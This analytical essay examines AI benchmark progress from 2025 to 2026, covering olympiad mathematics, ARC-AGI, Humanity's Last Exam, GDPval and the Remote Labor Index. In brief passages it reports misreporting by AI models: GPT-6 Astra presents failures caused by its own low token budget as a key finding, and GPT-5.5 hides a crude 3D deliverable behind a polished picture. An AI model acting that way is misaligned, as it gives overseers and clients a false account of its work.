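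One commenter on *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* disputed that description, arguing that a proof can in principle be translated into a formal language and checked by computer, so training may have just taught the model an internal version of such a checker. That would help little with tasks such as running a project, which have no exact standard of correctness. Another commenter replied that Brown only meant proofs are substantially harder to verify than numerical answers. Both points are reasonable. Success at the IMO is evidence that reinforcement learning could work without an automatic answer check. But experts nearly always agree on whether an IMO proof is valid, so that success is much weaker evidence about work whose quality they dispute.

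### The case for a larger advance

People who saw a larger advance pointed to the kind of system used. A year earlier, DeepMind had needed specialised systems and human translators. In 2025, two companies did better with language models, apparently by different methods. Google's Thang Luong described its model in Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) as "very close to the main Gemini model" that people were already using. Brown said that OpenAI's model wasn't IMO-specific either.

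Wei compared the result with older benchmarks by how long each problem takes top human contestants. A problem takes them about 0.1 minutes on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions, one minute on MATH, ten on AIME and 100 at the IMO. This comparison resembles METR's time horizon, but Wei's times are rough estimates. Solving five IMO problems also doesn't show that a model can do other kinds of work that take people 100 minutes.

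In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* (2025), Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis called the results "awfully impressive" and concluded that there had been significant progress. But neither company had explained why its model was so much better than earlier ones, so they saw little reason to assume that the techniques would work outside mathematics. They also doubted OpenAI's claim that its model was general, because it wrote in a clipped, muttering style unlike that of other language models and solved Problem 2 with more than 300 lines of algebra, while Deep Think gave a classical geometric proof.

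Even one of the best-known sceptics accepted that AI had improved at mathematics in the summer of 2025. The disagreement was about how far the improvement would spread.

### Why an unreleased model is awkward evidence

Neither gold-medal model was available to the public in July, so adding them to a graph of released models would exaggerate the pace of progress. Suppose capabilities double every six months and a company's internal model is always six months ahead of its products. Someone who compared today's internal model with a product released six months ago would see two doublings in six months instead of one.

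The computation used also makes comparison difficult. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, used a series of prompts to get the released Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve the same five problems. As Marcus noted, they had to give it specific hints for two of the problems, so this wasn't a fair gold medal. But it suggests that part of the gap between 13 points and 35 came from how people ran the models. If so, the experimental models were a smaller step than they appeared, and released models were better at mathematics than MathArena's scores implied.

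For the argument about GPT-5, the existence of OpenAI's model matters more than its exact score. Wei's announcement said that GPT-5 was coming soon, but that OpenAI didn't plan to release anything with this level of mathematical ability for several months. Anyone disappointed by GPT-5 in August therefore already had evidence that OpenAI's research was ahead of what was available to ChatGPT's users. The gold medal made it hard to argue from GPT-5 alone that OpenAI had run out of ways to improve its models.

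### What happened at the next Olympiad

Released models caught up within months. In January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt said in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* that basically every frontier model had achieved gold on the 2025 IMO. The problems and solutions had been public for half a year by then, so some models may have seen them in training.

The Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu (known in English as RedNote) both reported perfect scores of 42 on the new problems from the July 2026 contest in Shanghai, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026). Only seven of the 666 human contestants matched them. The companies received the problems after the students had finished, had to answer within a set time, and sent their solutions to the organisers for marking. RedNote used the lightest model in its family,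 according to Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026).

Companies testing their own systems reported perfect scores, and so did an outside tester. The investor Deedy Das gave the problems to four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported 42 points for each. Even a very cheap model could win gold. In Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30, one point above that year's gold threshold, at a cost of 12 cents.

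Burnham's objection doesn't apply to these results, because a perfect score includes the hardest problem. The threshold for gold was back down to 29, which suggests that contestants found the problems harder than in 2025. The best publicly available model scored about 13 points in July 2025 and 42 in 2026, and GPT-5 scored 16 near the start of that rise. The two tests used different problems and graders, but the gain is far too large for that to explain, and it rules out a lasting plateau in contest mathematics after GPT-5. The scores can't show whether progress sped up, because models had reached the maximum.

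In July 2025, experts disagreed more about AI's prospects in mathematical research than about its contest results. Reuters' *Google and OpenAI’s AI models win milestone gold at International Mathematical Olympiad* cited an expert who thought AI was less than a year from helping to solve open problems. Marcus and Davis called a prediction of world-class AI mathematicians within a year "pure fantasy". Litt, whom Willison (2025) quoted, was impressed by the gold medals but wrote that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon.

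In October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, which is half of a Millennium Prize problem (Kagan-Kans, *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, 2026). On 20 November, sixteen months after the gold medals, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

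## Which hard benchmarks did 2025 models still fail, and how fast did scores move?

While experimental models were reaching gold-medal scores at the Mathematical Olympiad, released ones still failed more than four-fifths of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, which ordinary people can solve in a few minutes. They also got about three-quarters of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam wrong. Transformer cited GPT-5's ARC-AGI-2 result as one reason people were underwhelmed by the model. Scores like these show a gap between AI and people, but they would show a slowdown only if the gap had started to close more slowly than before.

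### Puzzles for ordinary people

Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The test taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts to get the result exactly right. In one example from *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), the test taker has to crop the picture to a framed area, resize the coloured shapes and fit each one into the hole that matches it.

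The puzzles need no language or specialist knowledge. They are hard for models because several rules interact or each step depends on the previous result. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that, on the first version of the test, more than 90% of AI systems solved the puzzles that needed one simple change, but the success rate was under 10% on those that needed several steps of abstract reasoning.

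Individual testers, who came from the general public, got about two-thirds of the grids they attempted right. The often-quoted human score of 100% means that at least two testers solved each puzzle, since the makers kept only puzzles that met this standard.

In May 2025, the best models scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, where Chollet and colleagues treat anything under 5% as noise. Grok 4 raised the record to about 16% in July. GPT-5 then scored only 9.9%, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*. On a set of 120 puzzles, GPT-5 would have solved roughly 12 and Grok 4 roughly 19, a difference that could partly be luck. GPT-5 was also cheaper, at 73 cents a puzzle compared with $2 to $4 for Grok 4. Still, OpenAI had promoted its ARC-AGI results at earlier launches and left them out of GPT-5's.

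### An exam made of questions that models failed

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions in over a hundred academic subjects. One asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Another asks for the closed syllables in a verse of Biblical Hebrew, according to recent research on medieval pronunciation. Most questions need a short exact answer, which a language model checks against the answer key. About a quarter are multiple choice. There is no natural human score because nobody is an expert in all the subjects.

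For *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), contributors tried each question on several leading models, and only questions the models failed went to human reviewers. About 13,000 questions passed this stage, and the reviewers kept fewer than a quarter of them. The low scores at launch were therefore partly due to this selection. GPT-4o got 2.7% and o1 got 8.0%, while o3-mini got 13.4% on the questions without images.

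The wiki article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists results from 15 August 2025 by Scale AI, one of the exam's two creators. GPT-5 scored 25.3%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 21.6% and Claude Opus 4.1 at 11.5%. Models also have to state how sure they are of each answer. The typical gap between confidence and accuracy was 50 points for GPT-5 and more than 70 for the other two, so GPT-5 was still very overconfident, but less so than the others.

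The answer key for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) contains many errors. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. HLE's makers partly replicated this finding, according to a later version of their paper, *Humanity's Last Exam*. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) then checked the whole exam, accepting 668 questions unchanged, correcting 1,143 and leaving 689 unresolved. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average after the corrections.

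Keeping only the questions that models fail raises the share with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one of those questions correctly is marked wrong. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and models can answer 80% of the rest. The filter removes 760 questions with correct keys and leaves 190, along with all 50 that have wrong keys. The share with wrong keys rises from 5% to 21% before any reviewer sees the questions.

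If a fifth of the answer keys are wrong, a perfect model scores only about 80%, and every real gain looks a fifth smaller than it is. These errors make AI look weaker than it is, but they don't make progress appear to slow until scores get close to that maximum, and scores in 2025 were far below it.

### What the scores did next

The table gives the best score by a released model at four points in time. Only the first two rows were available in August 2025.

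| Period | ARC-AGI-2 | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 3% (o3) | 13% (o3-mini, text only) |
| GPT-5's release | 16% (Grok 4) | 25% (GPT-5) |
| End of 2025 | 38% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 38% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Autumn 2026 | 96% (GPT-6.2) | 65% (Claude Fable 5.1, with tools) |

The late-2025 ARC-AGI-2 figure, dated 5 December, comes from ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the test. The late-2025 HLE figure comes from a January article by the University of Sydney (2026). The autumn 2026 figures come from ARC Prize's *Results* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

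Scores on both tests rose at least as fast after GPT-5's release as before it. The HLE record rose by about 12 points in the six months before the release and by 13 in the three and a half months after it. GPT-5 did not raise the ARC-AGI-2 record, but that record more than doubled over the next four months.

However, rising gains on a test like this don't prove that progress sped up. When models fail almost all of a test, their scores start near zero, where even large improvements in ability hardly show. The winner of a 2020 competition on the first version of ARC-AGI scored 17% on that version, and o3 scored 53%. On ARC-AGI-2, the same two systems scored 1.6% and 3.0%, so five years of progress added only 1.4 percentage points.

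On Epoch AI's index, the frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year, and the first version of ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. If ARC-AGI-2 had the same slope, a steady rise at that pace would take the record from 3% to 37% after one year and 92% after two. The score would gain 34 percentage points in the first year and 55 in the second, even though the models improved at the same rate throughout. The actual record reached 38% in about seven months, which is faster than in this example, but ARC-AGI-2's true slope may be steeper.

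Mixing results from different sources can also make progress look stalled when it isn't. There's AI For That's list *Humanity's Last Exam*, which includes companies' own figures, gives 44.4% for both Grok 4 Heavy in July 2025 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. These scores aren't directly comparable, because Grok 4 Heavy was an expensive version of Grok 4 that ran several agents at once, and xAI let it use tools. In Scale AI's own tests, the top score rose from GPT-5's 25.3% to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 45.9% over about the same period.

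### FrontierMath and SimpleBench

Professional mathematicians wrote FrontierMath's problems, and a program can check each answer. The research-level problems in Tier 4, the hardest tier, can take a specialist days. Most of the benchmark's problems are unpublished, so models can't rely on remembered solutions. In Epoch AI's August 2025 tests, GPT-5 solved about a quarter of the main set and fewer than one in ten Tier 4 problems.

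Thirteen months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of Tier 4, the hardest mathematics benchmark that GPT-5 faced. Claude Fable 5 scored 87.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol 83.0%. Astra's score leaves the benchmark almost no room to measure further progress. The revision prevents an exact comparison with 2025 scores, but it can't plausibly account for a rise this large.

On HLE, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% with tools, while Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released just before it, scored 65.0%. So the same model can saturate one hard test and trail a rival on another. GPT-5 similarly trailed Grok 4 on ARC-AGI-2.

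SimpleBench tests common sense with multiple-choice questions that look like puzzles but contain a detail that makes the obvious calculation pointless. One question describes someone adding ice cubes to a frying pan while an egg cooks, gives enough numbers to calculate how many went in, and asks how many whole cubes are in the pan at the end. The answer is none, because they melt. People get more than four-fifths of the questions right, while GPT-5 got a little over half and scored below Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sceptics have a good point about reliability, which is a separate matter from how fast models were improving on such questions, since a model that can solve hard mathematics problems but overlooks the fact that ice melts may fail in ways its users don't expect.

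### A coding test that almost stopped rising

SWE-bench Verified supports the case for a slowdown better, because models no longer scored near zero on it. Its tasks are real bugs and feature requests from open-source software. The model gets the code and a description of the problem, and a program tests its changes. People had already solved every task, and their solutions serve as the human reference.

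Anthropic reported nearly 73% for its Claude 4 models in May 2025 and 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 two days before GPT-5's launch. GPT-5 scored 74.9%, raising the record by less than half a point. Even the whole rise since May, about two points, is within the margin of error. GPT-5 also performed about the same as o3 on several other coding tests, according to Transformer.

Part of the explanation could be that the remaining problems were harder, or that no model could pass some of them. One way to allow for this is to compare odds, the ratio of successes to failures, which can keep growing as a score approaches 100%. The scores OpenAI reported give odds of 0.45 for GPT-4o, 2.24 for o3 and 2.98 for GPT-5. The odds grew by about 16% a month from GPT-4o to o3, but only 8% a month from o3 to GPT-5.

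The result changes if some problems are impossible to pass, for example because their tests reject correct solutions. The table shows the monthly growth in the odds with various shares of problems removed as impossible.

| Impossible problems | GPT-4o to o3 | o3 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 8% |
| 10% | 18% | 12% |
| 18% | 22% | 20% |

If 18% of the problems were impossible, the slowdown would almost disappear. The share can't be much higher than that, because Claude Opus 4.5 passed more than 80% of the problems in November 2025. But it was probably well above zero. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026, after finding that many of the problems models kept failing had tests that rejected correct solutions.

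Faulty problems and scores already near the ceiling therefore probably explain most of the plateau, though progress in this skill may have slowed modestly. The scores depend too much on the testing set-up to show whether it did. Obsolete's figure of 65% for GPT-5 is ten points below OpenAI's, a bigger difference than the whole gain from o3 to GPT-5.

### Did companies train for the tests?

Sceptics can answer that fast-rising scores show only that companies practised for the tests. ARC-AGI-2 was supposed to prevent this by keeping its scoring puzzles unpublished, but a company can practise on similar ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the next version of the test, explains that a model can invent such puzzles, solve them, check the solutions with a program and then train on its own successful reasoning. Repeating this could produce millions of examples, until few hidden puzzles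 differ much from those the model has trained on.

ARC Prize believes that something like this happened, by accident or on purpose. Its evidence comes from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The foundation's software presents the grids as plain numbers and doesn't mention ARC-AGI or colours, yet the model referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours that ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC material, but Chollet, Knoop and colleagues say in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) that they can't tell how much this helped.

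The foundation's 2025 competition gives some idea of how far specialised training can go. The winning team trained a small model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) on artificial puzzles, then kept training it on each new puzzle during the test. It scored 24% on a different set of hidden puzzles of similar difficulty, well above Grok 4's 16%. A network with only 7 million parameters, built for this kind of puzzle, reached 8%, not far below GPT-5. A model can therefore get a low score on ARC-AGI-2 without much general intelligence, and a company could probably have gained ten or twenty points by preparing for the test.

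This weakens ARC-AGI-2 as evidence for both sides. If Grok 4's lead came partly from closer preparation, GPT-5's lower score was a less meaningful failure than it seemed, and the jump to 38% by December may exaggerate how much models improved at solving unfamiliar problems. The same worry applies to HLE, whose questions are public, though its makers keep a private set to detect overfitting. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* explains that they also removed questions that a model could answer only with a web search, if auditors found the answers easy to look up. That removal dates from April 2025 and can't stop a model with web access from finding discussions of the exam posted since, so the 65% with tools in 2026 shouldn't be read as a simple continuation of the earlier scores.

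### Did companies buy the gains with computing power?

More inference compute raises scores. On one puzzle from the first version of ARC-AGI, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens, while the Deep Think version used 138,000. The company Poetiq built software that makes Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and improve its answers. This raised the model's ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54%, but the cost per puzzle rose from 81 cents to $31.

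ARC Prize publishes the cost of each result, which makes it possible to compare models at similar prices:

| Cost per puzzle | Summer 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Under $1 | GPT-5, 9.9% | Gemini 3 Pro, 31% |
| $2 to $4 | Grok 4, about 16% | Claude Opus 4.5, 37.6% |

Scores doubled or tripled within about four months at roughly the same price. Prices are an imperfect guide to computation because companies set their own profit margins, but more computation per answer can't easily explain the gains in this table.

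Ignoring cost can also hide progress. In December 2024, OpenAI showed an early version of o3 that scored 76% on the first version of ARC-AGI at an estimated $200 a puzzle, and 88% at $20,000. Eight months later, GPT-5 scored only 65.7%, but it cost 51 cents a puzzle, almost 400 times less than the cheaper o3 result. OpenAI never released the early version of o3, and the o3 it did release scored 53% at medium effort.

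### A new test

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in early 2026, is a new kind of test that gives companies less opportunity to prepare. Its small video games come with no instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. Scores depend on how many moves a model needs compared with people, so a model that eventually wins by trying everything gets little credit. Human testers could solve all the games, while the best models scored under 1% in March 2026.

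At first, the results supported the sceptics. GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Some drop was to be expected, because ARC-AGI-3 uses games, which require exploration and memory that static puzzles don't. But a drop this large suggests that progress on static puzzles, including in late 2025, had carried over only weakly to unfamiliar situations.

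Scores then rose faster than on any of the older tests. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% later in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% in September, using fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows that the score depended heavily on the test software. Astra scored 99.9% with software that preserved its private reasoning between moves, but 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes.

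Even 62.7% is far above what any model scored in March, so the software explains only part of the rise. Companies had several months to train on similar games, and nobody outside them knows how much they did. By November, models from Anthropic and Google had also passed 97%. Some smaller models still show the earlier pattern. Inkling 2 Small, which the American company Thinking Machines released that month, scored 82% on ARC-AGI-2 and under 3% on ARC-AGI-3.

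## How well did models do on real occupational tasks?

Two tests released in autumn 2025 measured how well AI models did the kinds of work people are paid for, and their results seemed to contradict each other. On GDPval, which OpenAI published in September, professionals judged the best model's work at least as good as a human expert's almost half the time. On the Remote Labor Index, released a month later, the best AI agent did acceptable work on only 2.5% of the projects. Neither result was available during the August dispute, but both tests included GPT-5.

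### How GDPval works

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations that together earn about $3 trillion a year. They come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product, and are the mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages, up to five per sector. GPT-4o classified each occupation's duties as digital or non-digital, and an occupation qualified if the digital ones made up at least 60%. The full list, in OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), includes lawyers, accountants and software developers, but also nurses, film editors, private detectives and concierges.

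People from these occupations wrote the tasks, based on their own past work. They averaged 14 years of experience, and OpenAI accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. Each task then went through about five human reviews, in which someone from the same occupation checked that it was typical of the job and that a colleague could do it with the information provided. The full set has 1,320 tasks. The published results cover 220 of them, five per occupation, and the median task in this subset takes an expert five hours.

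A task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and a deliverable, such as a report, spreadsheet, slide deck or engineering drawing. In an invented example that follows the real procedure, an accountant writes a task about a company that wants to check last quarter's travel expenses against its policy. The request comes with the policy and a spreadsheet of claims. The accountant produces a corrected spreadsheet and a one-page memo for the finance director. The model gets the same request and files and must produce its own spreadsheet and memo without asking questions.

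OpenAI runs the model on the task three times. Three other accountants compare each result with the human version, without being told which is which, and rate the AI's work as better, as good or worse. This produces nine verdicts. If two are "better", two are "as good" and five are "worse", the win-or-tie rate is 4/9, or 44%, although the AI beat the human only 22% of the time. Across 220 tasks, each model gets nearly 2,000 verdicts, and each comparison takes more than an hour on average.

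The graders could sometimes guess which version came from an AI. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

### The scores and what they imply about pace

| Model | Released | GDPval score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 12.5% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 35.2% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 39.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 47.6% |

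Claude's score counts wins and ties. The paper calls the other three scores "win rates" and defines them as the share of comparisons in which the AI's work was better, but they probably include ties too. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans* gives GPT-4o 13.7% for wins and ties together. If GPT-4o's 12.5% left out ties, the model would have tied with the human in only about 1% of comparisons.

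Anthropic's Claude ranked first in OpenAI's own test, more than eight points ahead of GPT-5. Claude did especially well on appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude won 48% of the time on PowerPoint files but only 14% on plain text, where GPT-5 won 22%. Claude also ran in Anthropic's own app, which has a feature for creating files, so its score partly reflects the app as well as the model.

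The score tripled in the fifteen months from GPT-4o to GPT-5, rising by about 21 percentage points a year. Most of the gain came between GPT-4o and o3, when the score rose by about two points a month. It rose by only one point a month from o3 to GPT-5, although Patwardhan and colleagues describe the progress of OpenAI's models as roughly linear. Progress also slowed when measured in odds, which grew by 13% a month in the first period and 4.5% in the second.

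These scores are weak evidence of a slowdown at OpenAI in the summer of 2025. GPT-5 beat o3 by less than four points, and chance could move each score by two to six points either way, depending on how much the nine verdicts on a task tend to agree. The result also becomes a speed-up if Claude Opus 4.1 replaces GPT-5 in the comparison. It came out in the same week and scored 12 points higher than o3, a gain of more than three points a month. That could exaggerate the speed-up, though, because OpenAI didn't test any earlier Claude model, and one may already have been ahead of o3 in the spring.

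GDPval provides good evidence that models improved a lot at office work between spring 2024 and summer 2025. It can't show whether this improvement was faster or slower than before, because OpenAI didn't test GPT-3 or the original GPT-4.

### When a higher score starts to save time

OpenAI calculated that GPT-5 completed the tasks 90 times as fast as the experts, but this leaves out the time needed to check its work. The paper also considers an expert who tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task if it isn't good enough:

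expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − w) × expert's time

In this calculation, an expert takes 404 minutes on average and a review takes 109. Ignoring the few minutes the model needs, trying it first saves time only if w, the model's score, is above 109/404, or 27%. GPT-4o scored far below this threshold, so trying it first would have made the expert slower. o3 scored above it. With GPT-5, the expected time is 360 minutes, a saving of about 11%.

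This simple model of how people work probably understates AI's usefulness, since an expert can often repair a flawed draft instead of starting again. Still, it shows that the same improvement can matter very differently to users. With GPT-4o they lost time, with o3 they saved a modest amount, and with GPT-5 they saved only slightly more.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used complete freelance projects instead of tasks written for a test. Most were samples of past work that the researchers bought from professionals on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. The index has 240 projects, each with the client's brief, any input files and the work the professional delivered. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some took more than 100 hours and cost over $10,000.

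One project is an animated advertisement of about 60 seconds for a tree-care company. The only input file is a recording of the voice-over, so the freelancer has to invent, draw and animate scenes to match it. Other projects involve 3D models, architectural plans, audio production, video games and data analysis.

Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects accepted.

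| Agent | Projects completed (of 240) | Automation rate, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | about 6 | 2.5% |
| Grok 4 | about 5 | 2.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 5 | 2.1% |
| GPT-5 | about 4 | 1.7% |
| ChatGPT agent | about 3 | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 2 | 0.8% |

Manus, an agent made by Butterfly Effect, completed only about two more projects than GPT-5, so the ranking means little. Many failures were easy to spot. About 36% of the AI deliverables were incomplete, and 18% included corrupted files. Agents delivered eight-second videos when the client had asked for eight minutes, and 3D views of a house whose appearance changed from one picture to the next.

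Evaluators spent only 11 minutes on each judgment on average, and Mazeika and colleagues report that the evaluators agreed with each other 94% of the time. Because nearly every project failed, that rate is weaker evidence of reliable grading than it seems. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of projects at random would also agree 94% of the time. But the failures were so plain that careless grading is unlikely to explain the low scores.

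### Why the two results differ

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Median time for a professional | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Unit of work | One task from a job | A whole freelance project |
| Typical files | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, drawings, web games |
| Context | Detailed request, usually with files | Client's brief, often with files |
| Success | At least as good as an expert's work | At least as good as the professional's and acceptable to a client |
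| Best score in autumn 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |

Length probably isn't the main reason for the gap, although the projects in the Remote Labor Index are longer and models did worse on longer tasks within GDPval. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that when newer models began to complete more of the freelance projects in 2026, they succeeded on long ones at least as often as on short ones. METR's time-horizon method therefore doesn't work on the index. Models still couldn't do some work that is quick for a skilled person, like transcribing music, but they took only a few minutes to finish some coding jobs that take people hours.

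A stricter standard of success can't explain the gap either. OpenAI asked other experts to review the work on which GPT-5 had lost, and they rated about 29% of it bad or catastrophic. Most of the rest was usable but weaker than the human version, and in some cases they preferred the AI's. Since GPT-5 lost about 61% of comparisons, around 18% of all its work was unfit for use. If GDPval had counted work as successful whenever a client would accept it, GPT-5 would have scored roughly 80% instead of 39%, and the gap between the tests would have been wider.

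I think the kind of work explains most of the difference between the Remote Labor Index and GDPval results. The few successes on the Remote Labor Index included reports, data collection from websites and code for interactive charts, which resemble many GDPval tasks. Agents also did well on some audio and image jobs. They usually failed when they had to operate professional design software or check their own work, such as an animation, by looking and listening rather than by rereading text.

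A whole project also gives a model more opportunities to fail. Suppose a project has ten parts and the client rejects it if any part is bad. A model that gets each part right 70% of the time will complete only 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, of such projects. The same model would score 70% if the parts were graded separately.

The two tests are therefore consistent. In autumn 2025, the best models could produce many ordinary office documents about as well as an expert but could hardly ever complete a multimedia project alone.

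### Criticisms of GDPval

The most important objection to GDPval is that each request explains the whole task in advance and the model gets only one attempt. In real jobs, people often have to work out what the task is. OpenAI acknowledges this with the example of a lawyer who may need to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right approach. To test the effect of giving less context, OpenAI cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. However, the graders thought that 89% of the original requests were about as specific as real instructions. GDPval is therefore a reasonable imitation of work that a careful manager delegates, but it doesn't test the manager's work of deciding what the task should be.

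Later models still had trouble with such context. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as planning a research project or designing a graphic in its house style. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but an employee who submitted the same work would have had to revise every task. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs gave no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. The researchers had left out one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could already do it well enough. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including newer ones, met the standard for employees.

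Graders' tastes also affect the scores. Two experts who judged the same piece of work agreed only 71% of the time. Formatting counted for a lot, and GPT-5 made obvious mistakes, such as black squares in more than half of its PDFs. OpenAI wrote a prompt telling the model to convert its files to images and check them before submitting. The black squares disappeared, and GPT-5's score rose by five points, more than the gain from o3 to GPT-5. Formatting is part of professional work, so it is fair to count it. But if a prompt can move the score this much, a difference of a few points between two models is weak evidence of a difference in underlying ability.

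A win-or-tie rate counts a slightly dull memo and a dangerous medical recommendation equally as losses. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losses, or nearly 2% of all its work, as catastrophic. By the paper's figures, trying GPT-5 first reduces the average cost of a task from $361 to about $307. If the reviewer missed every catastrophic error, an average loss of about $3,000 per error would cancel the saving. In many jobs, a wrong diagnosis or an insulted customer could cost far more. Human experts also make serious mistakes, but OpenAI did not measure how often its experts did.

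OpenAI also had an interest in the result, since it designed GDPval and sells some of the models. It ranked Claude first, which is good evidence that it didn't rig the comparison, and it published the 220 tasks so that others could repeat the test. But companies can now train for those tasks. OpenAI showed that this could work by training an experimental version of GPT-5 that did better on GDPval. The Remote Labor Index is less vulnerable to this because 230 of its 240 projects are private.

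In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object to choosing occupations by their share of the economy. They would focus on fields where the most capable models are worth their price, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and their test leaves out real estate and government. That makes sense for tracking where AI will have the most impact, but GDPval's breadth is an advantage for the 2025 debate because it shows that the gains since 2024 were not confined to programming and mathematics.

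### What the scores did next

GDPval's newer results are hard to compare with the original ones. Artificial Analysis now runs the tasks and ranks models in points instead of by how often they match a human expert. Claude Opus 4.8 led with 1,890 points in June 2026. On a second version of this ranking, Vellum lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 1,853 and Claude Opus 5 at 1,824. The two versions use different scales, so the lower numbers don't mean models got worse.

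The Remote Labor Index has kept the same measure, and its record has risen steeply:

| Date of test or model release | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which also gives 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Fable 5.1.

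Some of the rise comes from better testing conditions. For the 2026 update that included Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised its work as a demanding client would. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5. Better conditions can't explain the whole rise, because GPT-5.5 scored only 6.3% in the same update. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that Fable 5 attempted only 218 of the 240 projects, but it would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed the other 22.

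Human evaluators remained essential. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it to match human verdicts on older models, but the judge scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, almost three times its real score. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it delivered was a crude, untextured shape, which an evaluator could notice only by opening the 3D file.

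The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% shows that the low score in 2025 did not mean models were improving slowly. In the ten-part example, a model that gets each part right 69% of the time completes 2.5% of the projects, and one that gets each part right 92% of the time completes a little over 40%. Like ARC-AGI-2, the index barely measures progress while scores are near zero. Mazeika and colleagues partly solved this problem by also asking evaluators which of two AI deliverables came closer to satisfying the client. On that measure, newer models generally did better than older ones, even though nearly all their deliverables failed.

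The odds of success grew about sevenfold between the October 2025 paper and Fable 5's release in June 2026, and almost fourfold over the next five months. Both work out to about 30% a month, so the steep rise in 2026 does not clearly show that progress sped up.

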